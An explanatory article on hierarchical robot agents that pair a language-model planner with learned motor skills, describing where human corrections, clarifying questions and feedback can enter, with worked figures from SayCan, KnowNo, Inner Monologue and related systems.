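# Where human feedback should apply in robots that pair a language planner with learned motor skills

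## The parts of a hierarchical robot agent and the points where a person can correct it

A hierarchical robot agent is a robot whose control software has two learned levels. The upper level, the planner, is usually a language model or a vision-language model, which also accepts images. It chooses the robot's next step and outputs it in words. The lower level, the motor policy, is a neural network that turns camera images, joint positions and the planner's words into movements. Google, NVIDIA and the robotics companies Figure and Physical Intelligence have all used versions of this design in robots since 2022.

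These robots make mistakes in both the planner and the motor skills. A person nearby can restate the goal, name a different next step, replace the words that pass between the two levels, or guide the arm. A robot that reaches for the wrong object because its planner named that object needs different help from one that reaches for the right object and misses. Much of the research on correcting these robots is about where the feedback should go in and which level should learn from it afterwards.

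### From a spoken request to a moving arm

*Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (Ahn, Brohan and colleagues, 2022) introduced SayCan, an early robot of this kind. The paper gives the example of a person who tells a kitchen robot, "I spilled my drink, can you help?" A language model with no information about the robot may suggest that the person try a vacuum cleaner, which does not help if the kitchen has none or the robot cannot use one.

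Suppose the robot has a planner that takes account of what the robot can do. The planner combines the goal, which is the person's request, with an observation, which consists of camera images and joint positions. It then makes a plan: find the sponge, pick it up, go to the table and wipe it. Many systems never write out the whole plan. They choose one step, run it, observe again and choose the next.

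Each step corresponds to a skill, a short behaviour that the motor policy can carry out on request. Ahn and colleagues listed 551 skills for their kitchen, in seven families such as picking, placing and opening drawers. After choosing a skill, the planner sends the motor policy a command, here "pick up the sponge". In SayCan the command is the label of the chosen skill, so it always matches the choice. Later planners write their commands freely, so they can choose the right skill but word the command badly. For example, "pick up the sponge" doesn't specify which sponge to pick up when two lie by the sink.

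The motor policy now outputs a series of actions that bring the gripper down around the sponge. Each action for the SayCan robot specifies the gripper's position and orientation, whether the gripper opens or closes, how far the wheeled base moves and turns, and whether the skill is finished.

In symbols, the planner is π_H(l | o, g), the probability of each possible command l given the observation o and the goal g. The motor policy is π_L(a | o, l), the probability of each possible action a given the observation and the command. *Hi Robot* (Shi, Ichter and colleagues, 2025) divides control in the same way, except that the motor policy outputs a chunk of several future actions at a time, a refinement that is now common. The paper also points out that the planner is optional. If the motor policy can already carry out the request, such as "pick up the sponge", the robot can set l equal to g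 and skip the planner.

The motor policy π_L does not take the goal g as input. If a person wants a puddle wiped up and the planner sends "pick up the glass", nothing in the motor policy's input records the person's goal, and even a flawless grasp of the glass is a failure. The planner outputs words, not joint angles. If the gripper keeps closing two centimetres above the sponge, rephrasing the goal will not help unless the new words reach the motor policy as a command it has learned to follow.

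### How the levels learn

Most motor policies come from imitation learning, in which people perform the task and the network learns to reproduce what they did. People usually perform the task by teleoperation, driving the robot's arms directly while the computer records every observation and action. Training then adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that π_L gives high probability to the recorded actions. The amount of data varies considerably. *Helix* (February 2025), Figure's account of its first humanoid model of this type, reports about 500 hours of teleoperation. *Gemini Robotics* (2025), Google DeepMind's technical report on a rival model, describes thousands of hours collected over twelve months with a fleet of two-armed robots.

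A recording of joint angles contains no commands, so a person or a model has to add them. Shi and colleagues cut their demonstrations into skills of one to three seconds and labelled each one. Figure gave video clips to a vision-language model and prompted it for the instruction that would have produced the behaviour shown. The labels affect how well people can later correct the robot in words, because the motor policy can only be expected to follow language that resembles them.

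Robots trained by imitation are known to recover poorly from mistakes, because demonstrators rarely make them and so their recordings contain few examples of recovery. If the robot drifts a little to the left of the sponge, its camera shows a view that no demonstration included, the next action is likely to be worse, and the drift grows. The standard remedy is DAgger (dataset aggregation). In each round, the learner acts, an expert labels the states it reaches with the right action, and the learner trains again on the enlarged dataset. A person who corrects a robot in the middle of a run supplies the same kind of label. It can be an action, which trains the motor policy, or a command, which trains the planner.

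A value function estimates how much reward a robot can expect from its present situation. Ahn and colleagues set the reward at 1 if a skill succeeds and 0 if it fails. With no discount for delay, the expected reward is 1 × P(success) + 0 × P(failure), which is the probability of success. SayCan uses this probability as the skill's affordance score when it selects a skill. "Pick up the sponge" scores high when a sponge is in reach and low in an empty corridor. Human raters judged success for both the imitation-trained and the reinforcement-trained skills by watching videos of the robot, and two out of three had to agree.

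Most current systems use vision-language-action models, or VLAs, as their motor policies. Engineers make a VLA by further training a vision-language model until it outputs robot actions. Some represent each action as a string of symbols that the model predicts like words. Others, including Shi and colleagues, add a component that turns random noise into a smooth sequence of movements over several steps. In Hi Robot, the planner and the motor policy were both trained from the same three-billion-parameter model, so the two terms describe roles that nearly identical networks can fill.

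Two systems depart from this arrangement in opposite directions. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *HiVLA* that training a vision-language model on narrow robot data erodes its ability to reason, so they leave their planner out of the motor training. According to Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026), Figure trained its newest model, Helix 2.5, from random weights on its own dataset of human behaviour, whereas the previous version had started from a vision-language model.

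### Why the levels run at different speeds

A robot's goals change more slowly than its contact with objects. A person who spilled a drink will still want it cleaned up a second later, but a sponge slipping out of the gripper will have fallen by then. Large models also take longer to compute an answer than small ones. In Helix, the upper level has seven billion parameters and the lower level has 80 million.

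Hi Robot computes a new command every second, or immediately when the user speaks, while its motor policy produces chunks of actions much faster. Helix runs its upper level 7 to 9 times a second and its lower level 200 times a second, so the lower level produces between 22 and 29 actions for each update from the upper level. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02*, from January 2026, describes a third level below these two, which keeps the humanoid balanced and issues motor commands 1,000 times a second.

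The first Gemini Robotics model splits its motor policy between two networks. A large one in a data centre responds in under 160 milliseconds, and a small one on the robot turns that response into movement. About 250 milliseconds pass between an observation and the resulting chunk of actions. Each chunk holds several actions, so the robot still carries out an effective 50 a second, or about a dozen before it can respond to a new image. NVIDIA's *GR00T N1* (2025) also pairs a vision-language module with a separate network for motion.

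Planners have not sped up to match. Google released its current one, Gemini Robotics ER 2, in July 2026. Hansen and Xu (2026) write in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* that it can hand motor execution to any VLA. The model accepts at most one frame of video a second, according to Google's developer guide, *Robotics with streaming*. The guide recommends a "heartbeat", in which the software sends the latest frame with a short prompt once a second, and the model acknowledges that the step is going well, sends the next instruction, or closes the task.

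These rates limit what a person can review. A Helix action is a list of 35 numbers, one for each joint or direction of movement, and at 200 actions a second nobody can check the resulting 7,000 numbers as they are produced. To correct motion, a person can instead stop the robot, take over by teleoperation, describe what is wrong as it happens, or watch the video later, as SayCan's raters did. People can read commands as they are issued, at a few words a second, but a skill that lasts one to three seconds leaves little time to judge the command and object before the arm starts moving. Requiring a person to approve every command in advance would slow the robot to that person's speed, while letting them watch and interrupt would not. If the system writes out a plan, a person can read it before anything moves, but even a sensible plan contains no information about how the gripper will close.

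Hansen and Xu report Google's tests of whether the planner could do the watching instead. When ER 2 sorted video frames into five bands of progress, from just begun to nearly complete, it chose the right band 57.4 per cent of the time. Some of its errors will be harmless, since frames at 39 and 41 per cent fall into different bands. It located the exact moment of an event, such as when to stop pouring coffee, with 91.3 per cent accuracy, but its answers were off by an average of 0.96 seconds. A robot taking 50 actions a second would take 48 in that time, and if it stopped pouring that late, a full cup would overflow for about a second.

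### Four places to put a correction

In the spill example, a person can change four things. The table gives each with something the person might say.

| Correction point | What the person changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Goal or plan | The goal g, or the steps the planner derives from it | "Only dry the table. Leave the glass, I'm still drinking from it." |
| Choice of skill | Which skill comes next | "Get the sponge before you go to the table." |
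| Command | The text l that the motor policy receives | "Pick up the yellow sponge beside the sink," in place of "pick up the sponge" |
| Motion | The action a | "Lower, and a bit to the left," or a hand on the controls |

People don't sort their corrections this way when they speak. Shi and colleagues want a robot to handle remarks such as "you have to get lower, otherwise you'll keep missing". This remark is about motion, but it goes to the planner. It can help only if the planner has a command for "lower" and the motor policy has learned to carry it out. To prepare Hi Robot for such corrections, they extracted small movements from the recorded actions and labelled them with phrases like "move the right arm to the left". These phrases are language motions, which are commands that describe a movement rather than an object or a result.

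Other remarks depend on what the robot can see. If a person says "That's not trash" while the robot is holding a bowl, the planner needs the camera image to identify the bowl as the object they mean. A planner that works on text alone, as SayCan's did, cannot do this.

Not every design offers all four points. In Helix, the upper level passes the lower one a latent vector, a list of numbers that the two networks learned to use between them in training. A person can still tell the robot what to do at the top level and take hold of its arms, but can't read or replace the message between the levels as they could a sentence. Yang and colleagues also distinguish explicit, readable links from implicit ones. Their planner uses an explicit link and adds to its short instruction a box drawn around the target object in the image. If there were two sponges by the sink, a person could in principle correct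 the robot's choice by moving the box, which is quicker than describing the right sponge.

The robot can also ask a person for help. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes a new Google DeepMind test that measures, among other things, whether the planner can predict that a task is impossible and request human help when it is uncertain.

### Steering a run and training a model

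Corrections also differ in how long they last. Some affect only the current run. When a user tells Hi Robot "leave it alone", the planner immediately computes a new command, and once the matter is settled, the user can signal that the robot can return to the previous one. This doesn't change the weights of either network, so if the same situation arises tomorrow, the robot may well make the same mistake and need the same correction. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2* also advertises that users can redirect the robot in everyday language while it works.

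Training on corrections changes the model's weights. For each correction, the software stores the situation and what the person wanted as a new training example. An example for π_H contains an observation, a goal and a corrected command, while an example for π_L contains an observation, a command and a corrected action. One correction can serve as both an immediate override and a training example. In YAY Robot, a 2024 system, a spoken override takes effect at once and later becomes training data for the planner.

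A person can also improve a planner's behaviour by writing demonstrations into its prompt. The improvement lasts as long as the demonstrations stay there, which is longer than the effect of a single remark but shorter than that of training. *Gemini Robotics* reports tests in which a planning model controlled a real two-armed robot with no further training, so its weights did not change. When the model wrote control code without examples, it succeeded in 25 per cent of trials on average and never folded a dress. When it had ten demonstrations in its prompt and produced movements instead of code, the average rose to 65 per cent, and it folded the dress in five of nine attempts. The trials were few, and the two methods differed in more than the examples.

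A correction that helps the robot finish its current task can be a bad training example. Suppose the planner sends "pick up the sponge", the gripper misses twice, and the person says "use the cloth instead". The robot then dries the table with the cloth. If the software stores this exchange as an example for the planner, it trains the planner to avoid sponges, even though the sponge was a good choice and the error was in the grasp.

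## Correcting the choice of the next skill

A planner that picks from a fixed list of skills is easy to correct, because a person only has to name a different skill on the list. SayCan (2022), the best-documented planner of this kind, scores every skill before each step, so anyone who looks at the scores can see why the robot made a bad choice.

### How SayCan scores its options

A language model that writes freely may propose steps the robot can't take, such as using a vacuum cleaner it doesn't have. Ahn and colleagues therefore had SayCan's language model, Google's PaLM, score the labels of the robot's existing skills. The software formats the person's request as a dialogue that stops where the robot's next step belongs, and PaLM computes how probable each label is as the continuation.

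This gives p(ℓ | i), the probability that the skill with label ℓ is a useful next step for the instruction i. The number does not depend on where the robot is or what is in front of it. SayCan supplies that information by multiplying it by the skill's affordance score in the robot's present state s, written p(c | s, ℓ):

score(ℓ) = p(c | s, ℓ) × p(ℓ | i)

The formula assumes that a failed skill makes no progress towards the request, and that a successful one makes progress with the probability the language model assigned to that skill.

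Suppose a person asks the robot to wipe up a spill, and no sponge is in view. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Skill | Usefulness (language model) | Feasibility (affordance score) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Pick up the sponge" | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.06 |
| "Find a sponge" | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.27 |

Multiplying the language model's score by the feasibility score makes the robot find a sponge first, instead of closing its gripper on nothing. The software adds "find a sponge" to the dialogue as step 1, the robot carries it out, and the software scores the skills again. Now that a sponge is within reach, "pick up the sponge" might have a feasibility score of 0.9 and easily get the highest combined score. The loop ends when "done" has the highest combined score. "Done" has a fixed feasibility score of 0.1 so the robot stops if nothing else is feasible.

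The affordance scores come from several sources. Ahn and colleagues used a trained value function to score picking things up. Its outputs did not behave like probabilities, so they rescaled them by hand, treating 0.2 or less as impossible and 0.5 or more as certain. They scored travelling to a place with a formula based on distance. They always gave putting an object down a score of 1, because the language model could already predict that it only makes sense after a pick.

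### Where a person can step in

A person can change SayCan's choice through the prompt, the list of skills, the feasibility score, or by overruling the result.

The prompt contains 17 worked examples of requests and plans. Ahn and colleagues tested how the number of examples affects planning in a text-only simulation with 50 instructions. With no examples, the planner produced a correct plan and stopped at the right point 10 per cent of the time. One example raised this to 64 per cent, four to 82 per cent, and all 17 to 88 per cent. But if too many examples mention apples, the scores for apples become unreliable everywhere. Even writing "a" instead of "an" in a skill's label can distort its score. Adding an example to fix one mistake will therefore probably shift other choices a little too.

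Editing the skill list is cruder but more predictable, since the planner can't choose a skill that isn't on the list. Ahn and colleagues left drawer opening out of their main tests because the robot wasn't reliable enough at it for long plans. In a separate test, they added drawer skills and a few examples. The planner chose correctly for all 21 requests, but the robot completed only a third of them.

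Human feedback in SayCan mostly concerned how well the robot performed each skill. Raters watched videos of single skills and, by two-out-of-three votes, selected about 12,000 successes from 276,000 episodes that robots had recorded autonomously. These successes joined 68,000 teleoperated demonstrations in the training data for the motor skills. Raters could also exclude episodes that were unsafe or in which the robot had disturbed objects unrelated to the task. The same definition of success supplied the reward for the value functions, so it could affect the planner's choices through the feasibility score. Ahn and colleagues did not train PaLM on any of this feedback. Other raters judged whether whole plans were sensible, but their judgements served only to measure performance.

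A person could easily overrule the robot's choice, because the system already scores every option and could display the scores. Ahn and colleagues suggest that this could make the robot more interactive, but they did not test it.

It matters whether a correction changes the language model's usefulness score or the value function's feasibility score. Suppose the sponge is right in front of the robot, but the value function wrongly gives "pick up the sponge" a feasibility of 0.1, while "find a sponge" has 0.9. The person says, "It's right there, pick it up." If the software adds this remark to the prompt, usefulness might rise from 0.6 to 0.8 for picking up the sponge and fall from 0.3 to 0.15 for finding one (these numbers are all invented). Multiplying usefulness by feasibility then gives 0.08 for picking it up and 0.135 for finding one, so the robot still goes to look for a sponge. If the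 software instead raises the feasibility of picking up the sponge to 0.9 and leaves the usefulness scores alone, picking it up wins by 0.54 to 0.27.

### What the feasibility score adds, and which mistakes remain

Ahn and colleagues gave 101 instructions to SayCan in a mock kitchen and asked raters whether the chosen skills would accomplish each one. The raters judged 84 per cent of the plans valid when the planner combined the language model's scores with feasibility scores, and 67 per cent when it used the language model's scores alone. When the model wrote its steps freely and each was matched to the nearest skill, 74 per cent were valid.

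The largest difference came in a family of 11 "embodiment" instructions, which tested whether the planner took account of the robot's situation. For example, the robot might be asked to put a can on the counter when it was already holding the can, or when it was at the table without it. The planner succeeded on seven of these instructions (64 per cent) with feasibility scores and two (18 per cent) without. On the 15 instructions that spelled out the steps, such as "pick up the apple and move it to the trash", it succeeded 93 per cent of the time with or without the scores. The feasibility score helps most when the right step depends on information the language model doesn't have.

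Many of the remaining errors occurred in long tasks, where the planner typically chose "done" too early, for instance after fetching one of two objects. It also had trouble with negation, as in "bring me a snack that isn't an apple", and with indirect descriptions, such as a drink with caffeine. In the embodiment family, most failures came from wrong affordance scores. Ahn and colleagues found that the planner could handle some negations if the language model first wrote a short explanation of the request and the software added that explanation to the prompt before scoring the skills.

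Overall, the paper attributes 65 per cent of errors to the language model and 35 per cent to the affordance scores. This split appears to cover only planning errors, since the figures follow a discussion of planning mistakes, and a caption in the appendix gives them directly after the 84 per cent planning success rate. An affordance error here is a wrong estimate of what the robot can do, which leads to a bad choice. Runs in which the choice was right but the arm failed don't seem to be counted. The number of errors is also small. If 85 of 101 plans were valid, 16 were not, so about ten errors came from the language model and six from the affordance scores.

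SayCan can't easily recover when a skill with a high feasibility score fails, because the planner receives no information about the outcome. Inner Monologue, a follow-up from the same year, added that information to the prompt.

### Robots that ask which skill to use

SayCan always picks the highest-scoring option, even if another scores almost as high. A near-tie can mean that the request was ambiguous, in which case the robot should ask for clarification. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) presents a method for this called KnowNo. In one example, a person says "place the bowl in the microwave" when there is a plastic bowl and a metal bowl on the counter.

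KnowNo's language model writes four different candidates for the next step. The software labels them A to D and adds E, "an option not listed here". It presents all five to the model as a multiple-choice question, and the probability the model gives to each letter serves as its confidence in that option. Comparing letters instead of whole sentences avoids a bias toward shorter options, because a sentence's probability is the product of its words' probabilities and tends to shrink with length.

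Language models can assign high confidence to wrong answers, so a fixed rule such as "ask if confidence is below 0.8" doesn't guarantee any particular error rate. KnowNo sets its threshold using conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns a model's scores into a set of answers with a known chance of including the right one.

1. Collect N scenarios and have a person mark the right option in each. Ren and colleagues used 400, which took between one and a half and four hours to label.
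2. For each scenario, compute κ = 1 − f, where f is the model's confidence in the right option. A large κ means that the model gave the right answer little credit.
3. Choose an acceptable failure rate ε and sort the values of κ from smallest to largest. The cut-off q̂ is the value at position (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up. With 400 scenarios and ε = 0.15, this is the 341st value.
4. In a new scenario, keep every option whose confidence is at least 1 − q̂. If exactly one remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks.

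If the new scenario comes from the same source as the others, its own κ is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking. It will therefore be no larger than q̂ at least 85 per cent of the time, and whenever that happens, the right option is in the set. (Ren and colleagues make the cut-off slightly stricter, to allow for an unlucky sample of 400.)

In another invented example, q̂ is 0.8, so a choice needs a confidence of at least 0.2 to remain an option. If the plastic bowl has a confidence of 0.5 and the metal bowl 0.3, both remain and the robot asks which one the person means. If the confidences are 0.75 and 0.1, only the plastic bowl remains, so the robot takes it without asking.

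A worse language model makes the robot ask for help more often, but the chance of including the right option stays the same. GPT-3.5, which was biased towards the letters D and E, would have asked for help 86 per cent of the time in the kitchen scenarios, compared with 67 per cent for Google's PaLM 2. Plans succeeded 87 per cent of the time with both models.

Errors accumulate in plans with several steps. If five independent steps are each right 85 per cent of the time, all five are right only about 44 per cent of the time. Ren and colleagues therefore calibrate on whole plans, scoring each by its lowest-confidence step, so that 1 − ε applies to the whole plan.

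They ran KnowNo on real robots, with these results:

| Task | Target | Plan success | Task success | Help requested | Plan success with no help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting toy food on a table | 75% | 76% | 74% | 58% of steps | 41% |
| Handling objects in an office kitchen | 85% | 87% | 76% | 67% of tasks | 62% |

The robot asked at least one question in 92 per cent of the food-sorting trials. Ren and colleagues had designed the scenarios to be ambiguous, so a robot given ordinary household requests might ask less often. With a simpler method, which adds options in order of confidence until their combined confidence passes a threshold, the robot asked questions in 81 per cent of the kitchen tasks, with the same plan success rate.

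### Why the guarantee stops at the plan

In the kitchen, the robot planned slightly better than its target of 85 per cent but completed only 76 per cent of the tasks. Ren and colleagues state their guarantee in terms of task completion, but their proof shows only that the right option will be in the set. To extend this to task completion, they assume that the text given to the planner describes the scene fully, that the person answers faithfully, and that the robot can carry out whichever step is chosen. They list these as limitations.

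The guarantee needs the assumption about movement because the calibration data don't record whether the arm succeeded. Each entry holds a description of the scene, the options and the right answer. A robot would therefore get the same q̂ and ask the same questions whether it dropped every bowl or none.

The guarantee is also an average over scenarios like those in the calibration set. A robot could meet an 85 per cent target by getting nearly all the clear requests right and doing much worse on the ambiguous ones. If its owner moves it to a kitchen with different objects, where people phrase requests differently, the guarantee will not apply until someone collects new calibration scenarios.

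### Asking fewer needless questions

Much of the work since KnowNo has tried to reduce the number of questions. Mullen and Manocha (2024), in *LAP, Using Action Feasibility for Improved Uncertainty Alignment*, revived SayCan's idea by multiplying each option's confidence by a feasibility score before deciding whether to ask. One version of the score is 1 if every object in the option is present in the scene and 0 if not. Another comes from asking a language model whether the action is "possible and safe". Putting a metal bowl in a microwave isn't safe, so that option drops out and the robot doesn't need to ask. In tests on a real robot, LAP needed over 33 per cent less human help than earlier methods at a success rate of 70 per cent. Its score is weaker than SayCan's in one respect, because SayCan's value function for picking was trained on attempts at the skill, whereas the language model's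 judgement doesn't reflect how often this gripper slips.

*Introspective Planning* (2024) also reports that KnowNo asks too often when the instruction is clear, and that having the language model first reason about the ambiguity reduces these unnecessary questions.

An independent comparison by Ivanova, Bakaeva and colleagues (2025), *AmbiK*, was less encouraging. They wrote 1,000 pairs of kitchen instructions that differ only in whether they are ambiguous, such as "pour it into a ceramic mug" and "pour it into a mug" when there are several mugs. They also distinguished ambiguities a robot should always ask about, such as personal preferences, from those it should rarely need to ask about, such as what to toast bread with. They tested KnowNo, LAP and a third conformal method with four language models, and all three methods performed poorly. They conclude that a language model's internal probabilities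 are probably a poor measure of its uncertainty. If so, better calibration won't help much, because conformal prediction only sets the threshold. When the scores don't separate clear requests from ambiguous ones, the robot can only reach a high target by asking about nearly everything. The four models, which include GPT-4 and Llama 3, are now old, and current planners may do better.

Another approach is to train the planner so that its scores separate the options more clearly. *CoFineLLM* (Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros, 2025) fine-tuned a small language model with an extra penalty that applies when the set contains both the right action and a wrong one, so training pushes the wrong action's score below the threshold. At a target of 95 per cent, the model asked for help at 9.7 per cent of steps, compared with 12.7 per cent after ordinary fine-tuning. The share of missions it planned without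 asking for help rose from 41.2 to 49.8 per cent. In layouts with unfamiliar objects, the help rate fell from 11.7 to 6 per cent.

These rates are far below KnowNo's, but the tasks were much easier. The planner had six possible actions in a simulated grid and received a text description of where everything was. Even so, a help rate of about one step in ten meant that half the missions included at least one question. The extra penalty also helped less as the target rose. It cut the help rate from 3.7 to 1 per cent at a target of 85 per cent, but only from 14.4 to 13.3 per cent at 96 per cent.

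KnowNo and CoFineLLM use the person's answer only to choose the current step. KnowNo doesn't train its language model, and CoFineLLM trains its model on plans prepared in advance.

### Counting the arm's failures too

Ren and colleagues hoped that later work would include the motor policy in the calibration, and some has. *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) sets the threshold for requesting an expert's help by running complete tasks and recording whether each succeeded. Dropping a bowl counts as a failure, just as picking up the wrong one does, so a clumsier robot should end up with a threshold that makes it ask for help more often.

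Jeong, Swamy and Bajcsy (2026), in *Learning What to Say to Your VLA*, also measure success by running the robot, but they don't ask people for any input. They leave the motor policy unchanged and search for commands it can carry out. For each task, a language model rewrites a sequence of commands in 16 ways, the robot tries them, and the best sequence becomes training data for a planner. A sensible command scores badly if the arm can't follow it, an idea that comes from SayCan's feasibility score.

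Jeong and colleagues also train a predictor of whether the new commands will do better than the person's original instruction. If the prediction is below a threshold, the robot keeps the original. Conformal prediction sets the threshold to limit how often the robot switches to new commands in cases where they would do harm. In familiar settings, the method improved on the motor policy's own performance by 24.7 per cent in simulation and 65 per cent on a real arm. It can't help when the motor policy lacks the skill, for example when someone asks a robot that has only learned to pick and place things to pour from a cup.

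The motor policy can also trigger the request for help. *INSIGHT* (2025) uses the uncertainty in a VLA's output, as it produces each action, to predict when the robot needs help. Predictors that tracked this uncertainty over time worked particularly well, and did best when people had labelled the training data in detail.

If the problem is in the arm's movement, asking a person which skill to use won't solve it, and the person may not be able to help at all. KnowNo assumes that asking always works, but *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026) trains the robot to ask only when help is likely to improve its progress, which depends partly on the operator's expertise. The operator can help by giving a waypoint, a position for the robot to move through, which can free a stuck robot without changing its chosen skill.

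## Telling the planner what happened and what is wanted

A person's answers to questions can improve a planner's next choice, and so can reports that the arm has just dropped something or that the person now wants something else. In *Inner Monologue*, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2022) turned such information into text and added it to the planner's prompt while the robot worked. They didn't train the language model further, so it could only respond to what the prompt contained.

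The planner receives three kinds of text. A success note reports whether the last skill worked. A scene description, which the software adds automatically, lists the objects in view or the completed parts of the task. The planner can also ask a question in its own words, which a person answers.

### A retry and a change of goal

After a missed grasp, SayCan's dialogue still lists "pick up the sponge" as a step taken, so "go to the sink" looks like the natural continuation. The kitchen version of Inner Monologue keeps SayCan's scoring rule but adds notes after the steps. Its prompt contains a worked example, outlined here, for a request to move a sponge from the counter to the sink:

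| Step | What the robot tries | What the added note reports |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Looking for a sponge | No note |
| 2 | Grasping it | The grasp failed, and a sponge is in view |
| 3 | Grasping it again | The grasp failed |
| 4 | Grasping it a third time | A sponge is in view |
| 5 | Travelling to the sink | No note |
| 6 | Releasing the sponge | No note |
| 7 | Ending the task | No note |

The software writes a success note only when it detects a failure, so a step without one counts as a success. The planner's prompt contains examples in which the robot repeats a failed skill, and the language model gives a high probability to following that pattern. The planner has no special rule for retrying. A scene note can lead to a different skill instead. In another example, the robot tries to pick up water, the scene note lists only tea, grapefruit soda and crisps, and the next step is to pick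 up the grapefruit soda.

A new goal enters the prompt in the same way. In one example, a person asks the robot to throw away the food on the table. The planner asks what food is there, and the person answers that there is an orange and a lime soda. The robot throws away the orange and picks up the soda, but the person then asks it to leave the soda because they haven't finished it. The planner's next step becomes "put down the lime soda" instead of throwing it away.

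Huang and colleagues wrote these examples to show the model what to do, but they also describe live demonstrations. When a person changed the goal during a task and later said "finish the previous task", the planner switched correctly both times. When someone said "please stop", it chose "done". In one demonstration, the researchers had deliberately made a purple block too heavy for the arm to lift. After a hint that the block was too heavy, the planner proposed finding a lighter one.

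Huang and colleagues say these abilities emerged without similar examples in the prompt. That seems too strong for changes of goal, since the prompt they print for conversations with people includes several examples of such changes, though none in which the robot returns to an earlier task. They also acknowledge that the planner did not show these abilities consistently.

### How much the extra text helped

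One set of tests used a real arm with a suction gripper. In the first task, the robot had to finish a stack of three blocks, two of which were already stacked. The bottom block was hidden from the camera at first, so the planner's list of objects was incomplete. In the second task, the robot had to sort toy fruit and bottles onto separate plates. The arm was normally quite reliable, so Huang and colleagues added random errors to its aim to make it miss more often. They compared planners given different kinds of feedback with an open-loop version, which received only a list of objects at the start.

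| Task (10 runs each) | Open loop | Objects after each step | Success notes | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finish the stack | 20% | 40% | 40% | 100% |
| Sort fruit from bottles | 20% | 50% | 40% | 80% |
| Average | 20% | 45% | 40% | 90% |

With both kinds of feedback, the robot completed 18 of 20 runs, compared with four in the open-loop version. The gain from using both is larger than the two separate gains added together, probably because many runs involved both a hidden block and a miss by the arm. The planner needs an updated list of objects to detect the block and a success note to detect the miss.

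The size of the improvement depends on how often the arm misses, and the paper gives inconsistent figures for the errors the researchers added. The standard deviation is 4 millimetres in the main text, but 15 millimetres for stacking and 7 for sorting in the appendix.

Huang and colleagues also compared types of feedback in simulation, with 50 runs per task. A success note covers only the last action, so it can't show that a tower has since fallen. They also tried a running list of the sub-goals achieved so far, which loses an entry if a block moves out of place. When the robot had to put blocks in bowls of the same colour, it succeeded 56 per cent of the time with only a list of objects, 70 per cent with success notes added, and 82 per cent with the list of sub-goals added instead. But when it had to move every block to one corner or side, the figures were 30, 28 and 30 per cent, so the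 extra text made no real difference.

In SayCan's mock kitchen, they ran 120 evaluations. In some of these, a person deliberately interfered to make a skill fail.

| Tasks | SayCan | With success notes | With success notes and objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No forced failures** | | | |
| Manipulation | 50% | 62.5% | 75% |
| Manipulation and travel | 50% | 50% | 75% |
| Drawers | 83.3% | 83.3% | 100% |
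| **Forced failures** | | | |
| Manipulation | 12.5% | 25% | 33.3% |
| Manipulation and travel | 0% | 25% | 75% |
| Drawers | 0% | 44.4% | 44.4% |
| **All evaluations** | 30.8% | 48.7% | 60.4% |

Success notes helped most when someone forced a failure. Without interference, they improved only the simplest tasks. The overall figures therefore depend on how many forced failures the researchers included, and a robot in an ordinary kitchen might gain less. The individual percentages are also rough, because values such as 62.5 and 44.4 per cent suggest groups of eight or nine runs, in which one more success would add over ten percentage points.

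The 60.4 per cent figure also depended on human help. A trained model produced the success notes, but a person listed the objects that the robot's camera could see. Huang and colleagues tested two automatic object recognisers on ten kitchen episodes to see whether software could replace this person. One missed 28 per cent of the objects. The other missed 12.5 per cent, but about 60 per cent of its detections were wrong. Both recognisers date from 2022 or earlier, and current vision models would probably do better.

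Free-form human feedback, including answers to the planner's questions and changes of goal, appears only in case studies. These show that a frozen language model can use this feedback, but they report no success rate.

### When the feedback is wrong or has no effect

The kitchen's success detector uses two models. The first takes an image from before the skill, an image from after it and the skill's name, and estimates the probability that the skill succeeded. If that probability is high enough, the second model looks at the same two images without the name and picks the skill that best explains the change. The detector reports a success only if the second model picks the skill the robot was attempting. Huang and colleagues added the second check so that the detector would less often report a failure as a success.

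A false positive makes the planner move on to the next step while the gripper is empty. A false negative makes the robot repeat a skill that has already worked. This is usually less harmful, although a second attempt to grasp a sponge could knock it out of the gripper.

Some invented numbers show why false positives matter. Suppose a grasp works 70 per cent of the time and the robot retries until the detector reports a success. The detector recognises 90 per cent of real successes and wrongly accepts 10 per cent of failures. On each attempt, the chance of a real success that it accepts is 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63, and the chance of a failure that it accepts is 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03. When the robot moves on, it is therefore holding the sponge 0.63 / 0.66, or about 95 per cent, of the time. If the detector accepts half of all failures, this falls to 0.63 / 0.78, or about 81 per cent. (The calculation assumes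 that every retry starts from the same position and has the same chance of working.)

Correct feedback doesn't guarantee a correct choice either. In some runs, the planner ignored the scene description and proposed skills for objects that weren't there. The prompt only changes the probabilities of the next steps, so a strong tendency from the model's training can outweigh a short note from a person, such as "there are no apples."

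The motor skills limit how much this feedback can help. If the arm never manages to grasp a flat object, even perfectly accurate notes on whether each attempt succeeded will only make the planner keep retrying. In one simulated task, the robot had to stack all the blocks in a particular place. It never succeeded when the planner had only a list of objects, and feedback raised its success rate to 6 per cent at most.

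### Remarks about things the robot can see

Hi Robot (2025) can act on a remark like "that's not trash" because its planner receives camera images. Suppose the robot is clearing a table and starts to throw away a bowl. When the person objects, speech recognition software converts the remark to text and the planner immediately receives it with the current images, which show the bowl in the gripper. The planner issues a new command, and the robot puts the bowl back down. The planner can also include a reply to be spoken aloud, which the software removes from the command before passing it to the motor policy.

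To learn this, the planner needs training examples that contain an observation o, a person's words g and the right command l. Recorded demonstrations supply o and l, because people have labelled each short skill, but they lack g because nobody was talking to the robot at the time. Shi and colleagues generated g by giving a large vision-language model the images and the skill label and prompting it to write what a person might have said just beforehand. For "pick up the lettuce", it might produce "Can you add some lettuce for me?" The planner then learns π_H(l | o, g) from the completed examples.

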